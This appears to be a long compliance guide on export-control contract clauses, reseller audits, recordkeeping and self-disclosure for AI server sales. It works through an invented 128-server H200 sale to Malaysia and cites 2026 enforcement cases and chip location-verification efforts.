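> Before each shipment, the Distributor shall give the Supplier the end user's legal name, company number and installation address, and a statement signed by the end user. The Supplier may withhold the shipment until it has accepted the end user in writing.

Without this clause, the maker might have to deliver 128 servers on a fixed date to a distributor that hasn't said who will use them. Dell has similar reseller terms, under which it configures and quotes each order for resale to "the End User".

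A ban on other sales keeps the distributor from changing the buyer later:

> The Distributor shall sell the Servers only to the accepted end user. Any other sale, lease, loan or transfer requires the Supplier's prior written consent. This consent does not replace any licence required under the EAR.

Suppose the operator runs out of money while the servers are in a Singapore warehouse. They would be worth about $29 million at about $227,000 each, the average price in the Georgia case, and the distributor might want to take the first offer. The last sentence of the clause prevents the distributor from treating the maker's consent as permission from BIS. Uvation, which resells Nvidia hardware, addresses a related misunderstanding by stating in its export terms that a sale to a customer in the same country can be a "transfer (in-country)".

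The distributor should also screen the parties shortly before delivery:

> No more than one working day before each delivery, the Distributor shall screen the end user, its owners and directors, every carrier and the delivery address against US restricted-party lists, and send the Supplier the dated results.

Without this deadline, a distributor could have screened Megaspeed on 20 November 2026, delivered on 24 November and missed Megaspeed's listing in between. The maker should still run its own check, because a distributor that finds a match loses the sale.

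Ownership can change between deliveries too, so the distributor should give a warranty (a promise that a fact is true) and report changes:

> The Distributor warrants that the attached ownership charts are complete and that neither its headquarters nor its ultimate parent is in Macau or a Country Group D:5 country. It warrants that the same is true of the end user, as far as it can establish after proper inquiry. The Distributor shall report any change in ownership, control or headquarters within five working days and before the next delivery.

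If a Chinese group bought the operator after the maker had delivered the first 72 servers, the maker should learn of the purchase under this clause before the other 56 left. The distributor may know little about the operator's shareholders, so the operator should give the same warranty in its end-user statement. A publicly traded company can't report every share sale, so the parties could exempt ordinary trading unless the buyer of the shares is on a list or gains control.

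If the distributor uses other resellers, they need to accept the same duties. Lawyers call a term that requires this a flow-down clause:

> The Distributor shall not use a sub-reseller without the Supplier's written consent. Before receiving any Server, each sub-reseller shall sign these export terms unchanged, including this clause. The Distributor shall send the Supplier the signed copy.

The words "including this clause" pass the duty on to each later reseller. Without them, a sub-reseller would have to follow the terms itself but could sell to another reseller that had never seen them. xByte's *Export Compliance Certification & End-Use Statement* (2026) shows the basic step, in which the reseller's customer must sign a statement accepting export duties when it buys Nvidia GPUs.

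Other companies allow more variation. In its software licence, Nvidia (2025) requires customers to sign agreements with their end users that are "at least as protective" as Nvidia's terms. Customers can then use their own forms, but somebody has to compare each form with Nvidia's terms. The 2026 version provides for Nvidia and its customer to investigate an end user's breach together, which would also be useful in an export clause. Under Sterling's *Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2025), the manufacturer's terms pass through to the reseller's buyer and take priority if the documents conflict. This removes the need to compare forms, but it passes on the export duties only if the manufacturer's terms contain them.

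The flow-down may also have to continue beyond the operator. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that data centres may need to amend their contracts with tenants, and tenants their contracts with their own customers. Otherwise the operator could promise to report who benefits from its computing power without the right to find out.

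### Clauses on reports, records and audits

A monthly report should identify each machine:

> By the fifth working day of each month, the Distributor shall report the serial number of every Server, and of every GPU in it, that it received, sold, returned or held in stock during the previous month. For each sale, it shall give the buyer's name and the delivery address.

A report that gives only quantities can hide a substitution. If the distributor sends 128 older servers to Malaysia and the H200 servers somewhere else, its totals still show 128 received and 128 sold. The clause includes GPU serial numbers because someone could remove the 1,024 GPUs and leave the servers in the rack.

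Access to records helps the maker answer questions about an old sale:

> The Distributor shall keep its records of each Server for as long as part 762 of the EAR requires, and give the Supplier copies within five working days of a request. The Supplier may share them with export-control and law-enforcement authorities. These duties continue after this agreement ends.

Without this clause, the maker can only ask for the files as a favour. A distributor that has lost the contract, or is itself under suspicion, may well refuse.

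Audit rights need more careful drafting because the distributor has the papers while the operator has the servers:

> The Supplier or an independent auditor may inspect the Distributor's records and stock once a year on ten working days' notice, and at any time on two working days' notice if the Supplier has an unresolved red flag. The Distributor shall obtain the same right for the Supplier wherever a Server is installed, and shall cooperate with US government end-use checks. The Supplier shall pay for the audit unless it reveals a material breach. These rights continue for three years after the last delivery.

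Many audit clauses cover only "books and records". Such a clause would let the auditor read the delivery note in Singapore but not enter the hall in Malaysia to see whether the servers were there. The operator has to grant that access itself, either in its contract with the distributor or in a separate agreement with the maker.

The notice period should give a company time to prepare for a visit, but not enough time to borrow or return machines to hide a diversion. Ten working days might be too long when the maker already suspects a diversion, so the clause sets a shorter period when there are red flags. The annual limit on routine visits makes the clause easier for the distributor to accept.

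The operator may accept an independent auditor more readily than the maker's employees. The contract could limit the auditor's report to serial numbers, installation addresses and evidence of a breach. The contract should also cover the period after the distribution agreement ends, since the operator may use the servers for years. The promise to cooperate with US officials makes it harder for the distributor to claim that it never expected a visit, though it doesn't give the officials legal powers in Malaysia.

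### Clauses for stopping a sale

The maker needs a right to stop delivery that doesn't expose it to a claim for delay:

> The Supplier may hold, recall or cancel any delivery, even after payment, while the Supplier has an unresolved export concern. The Supplier is not liable for the resulting delay. If it cancels the delivery, it shall refund the price unless the law prevents this.

Without a contractual right to hold or cancel orders for export review, a maker that finds a late red flag could have to choose between shipping and paying the distributor a penalty for every week of delay. ABMX's *Terms and Conditions of Sale and Limited Warranty* allow the seller to hold or cancel an order for export review even after the buyer has paid. The commercial code in most US states lets sellers stop goods in transit mainly when the buyer is insolvent or hasn't paid, so the contract should add export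 concerns as a reason.

The final clause deals with serious breaches:

> An unapproved resale, a false statement about an end user or owner, or a refusal to permit an audit is a material breach. The Supplier may then end this agreement at once and cancel all undelivered orders. The Distributor shall compensate the Supplier for its losses, including the cost of any investigation or government proceeding.

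Commercial contracts often give a company 30 days to correct a breach. A distributor caught selling to an unknown buyer could use that time to collect another shipment. A short correction period would still be fair for a late monthly report.

The promise to compensate, called an indemnity, is worth no more than the distributor can pay. A trading company with few assets couldn't cover the loss of a $29 million order, let alone a government penalty. For a large sale, the maker could ask for a guarantee from the distributor's parent company or a bank.

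### What published terms demand

Chip and server makers publish some of their terms, although their negotiated contracts with large distributors are usually private. The published terms differ widely.

| Terms | What they demand | Weak points |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's partner-programme terms | Access to monthly sales data from the partner's distributor, compliance with law, and an indemnity | They have no specific export clause, duty to name end users, control on resale or audit right |
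| Nvidia's *Terms of Sale* (2025) for its online shop | Purchase for the buyer's own use, compliance with the EAR and Treasury sanctions, and no listed weapons or military uses | The export clause has no duty to report a change of use or identify remote users |
| Dell's *Import/Export Compliance* | Own or internal use, transfers only in line with trade law, and a warranty that the customer is not a sanctions target | "Own/internal use" is hard to apply to an operator that rents out its servers |
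| Gigabyte's *Giga-byte Group Export Control Policy* | Answers to requests for information, compliance with licence conditions, and no listed weapons or military uses | The customer takes "sole responsibility" for licences, which can't remove the seller's own duties |

Nvidia's terms for its online shop are stricter on exports than its published programme terms for partners, even though partners may handle far more hardware. The shop's clause lists sanctioned countries such as Iran and Russia as examples. It doesn't name China, though the general duty to comply with the EAR covers the chip controls.

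Nvidia's human-rights policy states that the company requires all customers, resellers and distributors to follow US export-control laws. Nvidia also checks customers against US lists and hires outside researchers when it lacks information. The stricter duties may be in private contracts. But the programme terms include a clause making them the entire agreement on their subject, so Nvidia could not easily claim an audit right under them. Its strongest power under those terms is the right to terminate at any time, with or without cause.

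Dell relies more on controlling who joins its programme. Dell's *Terms and Conditions* require partners to pass vetting by Dell or an authorised reseller. A Dell compliance sheet refers partners to screening tools, a due-diligence guide for distributors and audit documents. These resources are practical help for a small reseller, but Dell would need a signed obligation to make the reseller use them.

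Makers also disagree with buyers about whose terms apply. Super Micro's *Standard Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) provide that they prevail over anything in the buyer's purchase order and govern "all past and future purchases". A buyer's form may also have a priority clause, and US courts often drop conflicting standard terms. ASUS's terms allow it to change its EU clause by updating a web page, but a buyer might deny agreeing to a change it never saw. It is safer to put the export duties in a signed agreement and get a new signature for important changes.

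### Following the resale ban down the chain

In the hypothetical sale, the distributor agrees to sell the servers only to the operator and includes the same restriction in its contract with the operator. If both companies keep their promises, the servers stay in the hall in Malaysia.

Suppose instead that the operator sells 40 servers to a broker in Kuala Lumpur two years later. This breaks its contract with the distributor, but the server maker is not a party to that contract. The distributor could sue the operator but might see no reason to, because the operator has paid in full and the resale has cost the distributor nothing. The broker may have no contract with the distributor or the server maker. Nvidia is another step away, since it sold the GPUs to the server maker.

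The EAR still applies to the broker and the operator. If their sale needs a licence, BIS can pursue them without a contract with them. But BIS first has to learn about the sale, and a break in the chain of contracts may leave nobody obliged to report it.

A different problem arises if the distributor buys for stock. There is no end user to name, so the maker must either refuse the order or waive the clause. A better arrangement would require separate consent each time the distributor takes servers out of stock. The maker could also keep ownership until it has accepted the end user, although this ties up its money and wouldn't physically stop the distributor from moving the servers.

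The maker may also discover a breach only after delivery, when it can no longer stop the shipment. It can cancel later orders, demand records and withdraw support, but because it has been paid, it may struggle to prove a financial loss. A fixed sum for each diverted server would avoid that problem, but whether a court will enforce it depends on the governing law. English courts may enforce such a sum if it protects a legitimate interest and is not excessive. Singapore's Court of Appeal rejected that test in *Denka Advantech v Seraya Energy* (2020), and courts there instead ask whether the sum is a genuine estimate of the loss.

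Recovering the servers can also be difficult, because a buyer who never signed the contract may have no duty to return them, and moving them to another country could require a new export permit.

### Reaching the end user directly

A maker has three main ways to deal with the gap between its contract and the operator.

| Remedy | How it would work in the invented sale | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
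| Third-party rights | The distributor's contract with the operator gives the server maker the right to enforce the resale ban | Some countries' laws don't recognise such a right |
| Direct end-user agreement | The operator signs the export duties with the server maker | It doesn't bind whoever buys the servers next |
| Authorised-reseller list | The maker supplies only distributors it has vetted and removes those that break the terms | Removal comes too late for servers already sold |

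A Singapore statute lets an outsider enforce a contract term made for its benefit, but Malaysian contract law generally does not. If the distributor and operator choose Malaysian law, a clause giving the server maker rights may therefore have no effect. Singapore law would be a better choice, and arbitration there would make a decision easier to enforce abroad.

A direct agreement is stronger because the operator makes its promises to the company that wants to enforce them. The maker can offer warranty service or technical support in return. Nvidia's *Services for DGX Products Terms and Conditions* (2023) show that this is workable, since they apply between Nvidia and the end user even when the end user bought its DGX server from an authorised reseller. A server maker could use the same arrangement for export duties and require the operator to confirm each server's location before it receives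 support.

An authorised-reseller list is useful before a sale, when the maker can still refuse to supply the chips. But being on one doesn't prove that a company is safe. Megaspeed, for example, had been an official Nvidia cloud partner.

For a sale as large as this one, the maker should use a vetted distributor and a direct agreement with the operator. Third-party rights are a reasonable fallback if the operator refuses to sign with the maker.

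### What a contract cannot do

A contract with a distributor can't remove the exporter's liability to the US government. Section 750.7 makes the exporter responsible for proper use of its licence, except for conditions directed at another party. If the buyer's US agent arranges the export and obtains the licence, the agent and the foreign buyer are both responsible. Even then, the seller can't go ahead if it knows of a violation.

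Under § 750.7, an export licence is void from its date of issue if someone made a false or misleading statement in the application or its supporting documents. If the distributor invented the end user, even an honest server maker may have shipped without a valid licence. The contract may let the server maker recover money from the distributor, but BIS doesn't have to wait for that claim or accept it as a defence. About twenty years ago, BIS proposed to charge Super Micro itself over servers that had gone through the United Arab Emirates to Iran, according to the agency's *Proposed Charging Letter*.

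Blocking statutes, which forbid companies to comply with certain foreign sanctions, can make some contract promises unlawful. The EU's, Regulation 2271/96, covers listed US measures on Cuba and Iran, not the chip controls. An EU distributor could therefore promise to follow the EAR's chip rules but might break EU law by promising to follow "all US sanctions". China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 is a greater risk for chip contracts, because it allows Chinese companies to sue those who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against them. A distributor with offices or assets in China should get local legal advice before it signs a clause that excludes Chinese customers.

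Under EU competition law, a supplier generally can't stop a distributor from accepting orders from customers in other EU countries. Dell's reseller terms therefore let partners in the European Economic Area resell to other end users within the area, subject to their trade-compliance duties. A consent clause for European distributors should allow refusal only on export-control grounds. If the maker used the clause to protect its prices or divide up markets, the export rules would be a poor defence.

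The monthly reports raise another competition problem when the maker also sells directly to data centres. In its 2022 guidelines on supply agreements, the European Commission warns such suppliers about collecting information on identified end users, with exceptions for purposes such as warranty service. Export compliance is a different purpose from selling, but the maker should be able to show that it did not use the reports for sales. The reports should go only to compliance staff and leave out resale prices.

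Privacy law affects fewer fields. It covers personal data such as a director's passport and an individual owner's home address, but usually not a company's name or a server's serial number. The distributor should tell directors and owners why it is collecting their data and who may receive it. EU rules can also restrict sending the data directly to a foreign authority, even if the distributor has signed a contract promising to do so. An independent law firm could keep the passport copies and confirm each person's identity to the maker.

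### Resellers' objections and the makers' reply

A small reseller can reasonably object to the cost. Ownership charts, screening and signed terms take about as long for two servers as for 128, and a large distributor can spread the expense over more sales. If the maker demands an audit every year, the reseller might lose money on the contract.

The maker can reduce this burden without dropping the checks by supplying the forms, paying for routine audits and requiring fewer site visits for small orders from established users. It still needs each reseller to name the end user on small orders, because otherwise it wouldn't notice if ten of them went to the same data centre.

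Disclosure is the harder issue, because a distributor's customer list may be its most valuable asset. Once the maker knows that the operator wants 128 servers, it could offer to fill the operator's next order directly at a lower price. An ordinary confidentiality clause might not prevent this, since the maker could use the information without revealing it to anyone.

The maker can answer that it needs the operator's name for the licence application, or for the monthly report if the sale needs no licence. Partners already give suppliers some of this information. Nvidia can obtain its partners' monthly sales data, and partners register individual sales opportunities with Dell under its *Deal Registration Terms*.

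This answers the distributor's objection to disclosure but not its fear of losing the customer. The maker should therefore promise to keep the compliance file from its sales staff and not to use it to approach the operator. It could also agree to pay the distributor a commission on any direct sale to the operator in the next two years. If the distributor still refuses to name its customer, the maker should decline the order, since it can't complete a licence application for an unknown end user.

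## Auditing resellers, keeping the file and reporting mistakes

The contract gives the server maker monthly reports and a right to inspect, but the maker will discover a missing server only if somebody compares the reports with the machines. A reseller audit is meant to make that comparison. The auditor chooses a reseller, reconciles its stock, samples its end-user files, visits the sites, writes up the findings and checks that the reseller has corrected any problems.

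### Choosing a reseller and counting its stock

Most makers can't audit every reseller every year, so they should start with those that could do the most damage. The main factors are the value of controlled hardware a reseller handles, where it sells, how much it buys for stock, whether it uses sub-resellers, and whether it has late reports or unresolved red flags. The distributor in the invented sale would rank high because of a single $29 million order for a company that rents out its servers. The maker should also pick a few low-risk resellers at random, because a reseller that knows it will never face an audit has less reason to keep good records. The sales manager who earns commission on the account should have no part in the choice.

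In the stock count, opening stock plus units received should equal the sum of units sold, units returned and closing stock. The auditor has to check this by serial number, because the totals can match even if one unit has been swapped for another.

Suppose BIS grants the licence for the invented sale. The maker ships 72 servers in January 2027 and the other 56 in March, once the operator has its new power supply, and audits the distributor in September. The distributor's monthly reports show no opening stock, 128 servers received, 128 sold to the operator and none left, so the equation balances. The auditor then asks for the operator's signed receipt for each serial number. The operator signed for all 72 servers in the first batch but only 40 in the second, so the distributor's own reports are the only evidence that the other 16 were delivered.

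### Sampling the files and visiting the site

The auditor next checks a random sample of the distributor's end-user files for the signed statement, ownership chart, screening results and red-flag log. If one file in ten is defective, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one bad file (1 − 0.9²⁰). But if there is only one bad file among 100, a sample of 20 has an 80% chance of missing it. Because random sampling can easily miss a single corrupt deal, the auditor should add every large sale, every new end user and every file with a late change of address to the sample.

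At the data centre, the auditor should bring the maker's list of serial numbers and not work from the operator's. A sticker proves little, so the auditor should switch each server on and read its serial number, and those of its eight GPUs, through the management software. The room's electricity use should also fit the number of machines running. For the invented sale, the visit might produce this result:

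| Where the servers are | Evidence | Servers |
|---|---|---|
| Running in the operator's hall | Serial numbers read from the machines | 108 |
| In the operator's spares room | Serial numbers read after the auditor switched the machines on | 3 |
| At the maker's repair centre | Return record and customs papers | 1 |
| Unknown | The distributor's report only | 16 |
| Total shipped | Packing lists and export filings | 128 |

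The 112 servers the auditor traced match the 112 the operator signed for, so the other 16 probably went missing between the Singapore warehouse and the hall. Those 16 contain 128 GPUs with a combined TPP of about 2 million, and are worth about $3.6 million. Payment records may show what happened. If the operator paid for only 112 servers, somebody else presumably paid for the rest.

A finding should state the evidence, the contract term or rule at stake, who must act and by when. The auditor should be able to check whether the action has been done, which is possible with "Distributor to send the carrier's records for these 16 serial numbers by 24 September" but not with "Distributor to improve tracking". The auditor should close a finding only after testing the correction, for instance by comparing the next three monthly reports with signed receipts.

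### What the maker must stop doing

The distributor may have an innocent explanation, such as a damaged pallet that an insurer is holding. The maker should ask for proof, but it can't carry on as normal while it waits. General Prohibition Ten covers moving, storing, financing and servicing an item as well as selling it. The 16 missing AI servers and the false delivery report could be enough to count as knowledge of a violation.

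| What to stop | Reason |
|---|---|
| Repairs, spare parts and replacements for the 16 servers | These count as servicing the items |
| Firmware, software updates and remote support for their serial numbers | An update can be an export in its own right |
| Credit or insurance arranged for the 16 servers | Financing is covered too |
| All deliveries to the distributor, including other customers' orders | The prohibition may not cover unrelated goods, but the maker can no longer rely on the distributor's reports |
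| Automatic deletion of emails, chat messages and support logs | Investigators may need them |

If the maker finds the missing servers in another country, it should also not try to bring them back without permission from BIS, because arranging their transport could itself breach the prohibition. Section 764.5 of the EAR lets a company request that permission.

Of the 112 servers that the auditor traced, all but the one at the repair centre are where they should be under the licence. But if the distributor lied in the documents supporting the licence application, the licence was void from the start and the whole order may have been an unlicensed export. The maker should take legal advice, and probably ask BIS, before it services any of the 112 again.

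### Inspections in the Super Micro server case

A US prosecution shows how a physical inspection can go wrong. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, published in March 2026, prosecutors allege that three men diverted a US manufacturer's servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. The three are Wally Liaw, a co-founder and director of the manufacturer, Steven Chang, a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, an outside broker. The release does not name the manufacturer, which is widely believed to be Super Micro, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*.

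The Southeast Asian company allegedly bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. False documents named it as the end user, and the manufacturer's compliance team wanted to see the machines. According to prosecutors, the defendants staged thousands of non-working replicas at the storage sites after the real servers had left for China, and used serial-number labels as part of the deception. Some replicas stood in a rented warehouse for the manufacturer's audit in August 2025. The defendants later used some of the same replicas to try to pass a Commerce Department inspection, which The Indian Express dates to December 2025.

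The release doesn't give the result of either inspection. Still, the allegations show that counting boxes and reading labels can't establish that a machine works or that the label belongs to it. Inspectors have to switch on a working server to read its internal serial numbers. The location was also a warning sign, since a company that has paid billions of dollars for AI servers would normally want them running in a data centre.

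Prosecutors also say a senior vice president and a general manager directed the orders and helped get them through internal approval. An audit team that reports to such people can't be independent, so it should report to the board or to a compliance chief outside sales.

The case is 1:26-cr-00100-ER in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice. UA.News' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case* reports that his sentencing is set for 8 September 2027 and that Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*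 (2026). Sun's plea doesn't prove the case against Liaw and Chang, who are presumed innocent. Super Micro is not a defendant and says it has cut ties with all three men. After an independent review, the company said in August that its current senior managers had not known of the alleged scheme.

### What each kind of check can detect

| Check | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
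| Paper audit | Missing receipts, unexplained payments, serial numbers that appear twice | Forged papers that agree with each other |
| Site visit | Missing or fake machines, an empty hall | Anything that happens after the visit, and remote tenants |
| Service and warranty data | A repair request from an unexpected country, or a large order that never generates one | Machines whose users repair them without the maker's help |
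| Location verification | A chip that can't prove it is near its approved site | Who is using the chip, and chips that have gone offline |

Service data takes little extra effort to gather because the maker already collects it. Over a year, 1,024 GPUs in heavy use should produce at least a few faults, so it would be odd for the operator to report none. A lack of reports is weak evidence by itself, though, because a large operator may keep its own spares and engineers.

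Location verification is the newest of the four. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a version in which a trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a signal to the chip, which replies with cryptographic proof of its identity. The response time limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets its reply within 8 milliseconds, the signal covered at most 2,400 kilometres there and back, and the chip is no more than 1,200 kilometres away. That rules out Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, almost 2,000 kilometres from Singapore.

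A slow reply doesn't prove that a chip is far away, so the method can only rule out distant locations. If a reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, which would include southern China, but it could equally be in Malaysia on a congested network. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), so the method may not distinguish two data centres in the same city. A well-resourced adversary might also be able to make a chip appear to be somewhere it isn't.

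#### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software, which can verify the location and identity of products for BIS audits. The tool already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, by Nvidia's count. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia will also continue visiting customers itself after shipment. Nvidia has not announced a start date, which chips are covered or what will happen to an operator that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also found no stated penalties.

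The operator in the invented sale is a non-US neocloud, so the requirement should eventually apply to it, but this may not help the server maker much. In a technical post from May, Nvidia describes a small program that customers install on their machines to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. Daily "attestation" checks use keys built into each GPU to confirm that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. But the service offers attestation only on Nvidia's two newer generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H200 belongs to the older Hopper generation, so the tool can list the operator's 1,024 GPUs but can't cryptographically confirm that they are genuine and untampered with. This may be a limit of the service and not of the hardware, since Transformer reports a successful demonstration of location verification on the H100, another Hopper chip.

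The maker also needs access to the results. The end-user agreement could require the operator to send a monthly export of its inventory and report any machine that has been offline for more than, say, three days. Most of these outages will be for maintenance, but if 16 machines go offline in the same week and stay offline, the maker should schedule a visit.

Resellers have a practical reason to cooperate. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a US reseller with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt the tool if that helped get customers approved. He also complained that honest customers who had already passed screening now faced another layer of compliance.

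#### The Chip Security Act

The US Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require some form of tracking. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then put it in its version of the annual defence bill, as The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November. On 3 December the last of the lawmakers whose approval it needed agreed to keep it in the final version, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not passed the defence bill as of 4 December, so exporters did not yet have any duty under the Act.

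Eastland describes the current text as directing the Commerce Department to require a "location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The inventory option could matter a great deal to exporters. An earlier version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have accepted periodic audits at the end user's site, or certifications by a US-headquartered company that controls the chips, as alternatives to timing signals. If the final law keeps those alternatives, a good serial-number audit might satisfy it. This may relieve companies that called chip tracking untested, though it may disappoint any that had hoped to replace site visits with software.

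### Official end-use checks

BIS does its own checks through export control officers at US embassies and consulates. Diaz Trade Law, a US law firm, distinguishes two kinds of end-use check. In a pre-licence check, BIS examines the parties and facts in a pending application. In a post-shipment verification, it establishes whether the goods arrived and how the customer is using them. BIS can carry out a post-shipment verification even if the sale needed no licence, so it could also visit the US cloud company's subsidiary in Malaysia.

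The embassy, the consulate or sometimes the host government writes to the foreign company and names the transactions it wants to verify. At the visit, which the exporter usually does not attend, the officer will want to meet someone who understands the whole business and someone who knows the particular sale. The company has to produce air waybills, invoices and customs declarations, and show the officer the servers or evidence of what happened to them. Section 762.7(b) of the EAR requires foreign recipients of controlled items to make their records available on request.

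A check can fail even when no goods were diverted. Diaz Trade Law cites a company that moved offices without updating its registration, a receptionist who didn't pass on the embassy's letter, and a manager who couldn't find a two-year-old invoice. The firm recommends giving foreign customers a one-page briefing that explains what a genuine request looks like and tells them to contact the exporter at once. Requests should come on official letterhead or from a US government email domain, and customers should verify anything else before handing over documents.

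If BIS can't complete a check for reasons outside the US government's control, it may put the foreign company on the Unverified List. It doesn't have to find a violation. The listing has three effects:

- Nobody can use a licence exception for a shipment that involves the company.
- For a shipment that needs no licence, the exporter must first get a signed statement in which the company confirms its identity, accepts its duties under the EAR and agrees to future checks.
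- Every export involving the company needs an electronic filing, whatever its value or destination.

Losing licence exceptions would hurt a data-centre operator less than it would hurt most importers, because few exceptions cover AI servers. The damage would come at the next licence application, when BIS would have to decide whether to trust a company it couldn't verify. The US cloud company's subsidiary could apparently still receive servers under the exclusion for US-owned companies, because that exclusion is not a licence exception, but it would have to sign the statement first.

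Under an October 2022 BIS rule, if a host government's lack of cooperation still prevents the check 60 days after a company is added to the Unverified List, BIS begins the process of moving the company to the more restrictive Entity List. This can happen even if the company has done nothing wrong and wants the visit to go ahead.

### Keeping the records

Part 762 of the EAR covers nearly everything written about a controlled sale, including licences, export filings, contracts, invoices, financial records, notes and correspondence. Correspondence includes chat messages, so if a salesperson arranges a delivery address by text message, the company must keep that message. Section 762.3 exempts some papers, such as warranty certificates, but an exporter of AI servers should keep those as well because they may show where a machine was.

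Exporters must keep records for five years from the latest of several events, including the export, any known re-export or diversion, and the end of the transaction. For servers shipped in March 2027, the period runs until at least March 2032. If the maker knows that the operator resold some of those servers in March 2029, the maker must keep the records for the resold servers until March 2034. Once a government agency has asked for a record, the exporter can't destroy it without written permission, even after the period ends. Since March 2025, the Treasury's sanctions rules have required companies to keep records for ten years, so many will find it simpler to keep the whole file for that long.

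The exporter may keep scans or electronic records instead of paper originals if the system can print legible copies and shows who changed a record and when. A shared folder in which anyone can overwrite a PDF doesn't meet this standard. Part 762 sets no fixed number of days for handing over records, so the request or subpoena will normally set the deadline. The exporter can test its filing by picking one serial number and seeing whether a colleague who didn't work on the sale can find its whole file within an hour.

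An index makes that possible. For the invented sale it could look like this:

| No. | Contents | When to add or recheck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Quotation, purchase order, reseller contract and signed export terms | At each amendment |
| 2 | Classification memo, datasheet and Nvidia's letter | When BIS amends the chip entries |
| 3 | Licence application, licence, conditions letter with the distributor's acknowledgment, and running balance | At each shipment |
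| 4 | End-user statements, with notes of the calls that tested them | When a fact changes |
| 5 | Ownership charts and register extracts | Before each delivery |
| 6 | Screening results, with the date of each list | At the order and before each delivery |
| 7 | Data-centre attestation, power bills, tenant schedule and TPP calculation | When a large tenant arrives or leaves |
| 8 | Red-flag log | When anyone raises a concern |
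| 9 | Export filing, invoice, packing list, transport papers and foreign permits | At each shipment |
| 10 | Serial numbers of all 128 servers and 1,024 GPUs, with signed receipts | At delivery, repair or return |
| 11 | Payment records, including any payment that a bank refused | At each payment |
| 12 | Distributor's monthly reports, audit findings and proof of correction | Monthly, and after each audit |
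| 13 | Service, warranty and location data | Quarterly |
| 14 | Letters from BIS and other authorities, with the replies | On receipt |

In the US-owned variant, item 3 would hold the reasoning for "no licence required", the monthly report and the notice to the recipient.

### Reporting a violation

A company that finds it has broken the rules can make a voluntary self-disclosure under § 764.5. For a serious violation, it sends BIS a short first notice and then a full account, normally within 180 days. The account should explain what happened, who was involved, what the goods were worth and how the company has fixed the problem, with the documents attached. The disclosure earns credit only if BIS receives it before the government learns the same facts from another source. An end-use check in Malaysia might reveal that the 16 servers are missing before the company reports it.

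The maker may not have violated anything in that case, since it shipped to the right place under a licence and the distributor may have deceived it. It would then be reporting someone else's violation, and BIS said in 2023 that it would count such tips in a company's favour if the company later faced its own case.

The maximum civil penalty for each violation is $374,474, as adjusted for inflation in January 2025, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For AI servers, twice the transaction value will usually be greater. It is about $7.3 million for the 16 missing servers and about $58 million for the whole order. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. BIS can also ban a company from exporting, which could be worse for a server maker than any fine.

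Actual penalties are often much lower. Under BIS's penalty guidelines, the starting figure in a case that isn't egregious is up to half of the transaction value if the company disclosed the violation, and up to the full value if it didn't. Disclosure also carries risks, because it gives BIS evidence it might never have found and doesn't bind the Justice Department, which has a separate policy for companies that report possible crimes. But BIS treats a deliberate decision not to disclose a significant violation as an aggravating factor. In its May 2026 guidance on chip sales to Chinese-owned companies, BIS pointed exporters to § 764.5. Greenberg Traurig's *‘Enforcement Pause’ Has Limits* says this may be a sign of closer enforcement.

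### Two settlements from 2026

The following two settlements mainly involved "EAR99" goods, which are subject to the EAR but not on the control list, and neither concerned AI chips. Most buyers can receive EAR99 goods without a licence.

Lambda Research, a US maker of optical-design software, agreed in October to a $2 million penalty for 66 alleged violations. According to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026), the company sold to Huawei's Japanese subsidiary through a Japanese distributor while the subsidiary was on the Entity List. Eleven of the alleged violations involved software keys and support subscriptions for Huawei Japan. Another 54 were automatic updates, 47 to Huawei Japan and seven to SiCarrier, a Chinese company that was added to the Entity List after it had bought the software. The last was a sale made without the required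 statement, through a Chinese distributor, to a laboratory on the Unverified List.

Selling through distributors did not protect Lambda, because the sales documents named the real customers. Lambda told BIS that an employee had emailed the agency in 2019 to ask whether the company could keep selling to Huawei Japan, but it couldn't produce documents to support this, and nobody seems to have followed up after the employee left. A saved email would not have made the sales lawful, but it might have supported Lambda's claim that it had tried to find out whether they were.

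Lambda notified BIS in July 2025 and sent its full disclosure in October. BIS suspended the penalty for a year and will waive it if Lambda commits no more violations and meets the other terms. These include naming at least two people to handle export compliance, training them within three months and completing an internal audit within nine.

Container Manufacturing, an Ohio company that makes equipment for producing drinks cans, settled ten alleged violations in August for $1 million. It had exported about $265,000 worth of parts to a Russian customer without licences. The company had screened the customer several times and found no match, but the parts themselves needed a licence for Russia.

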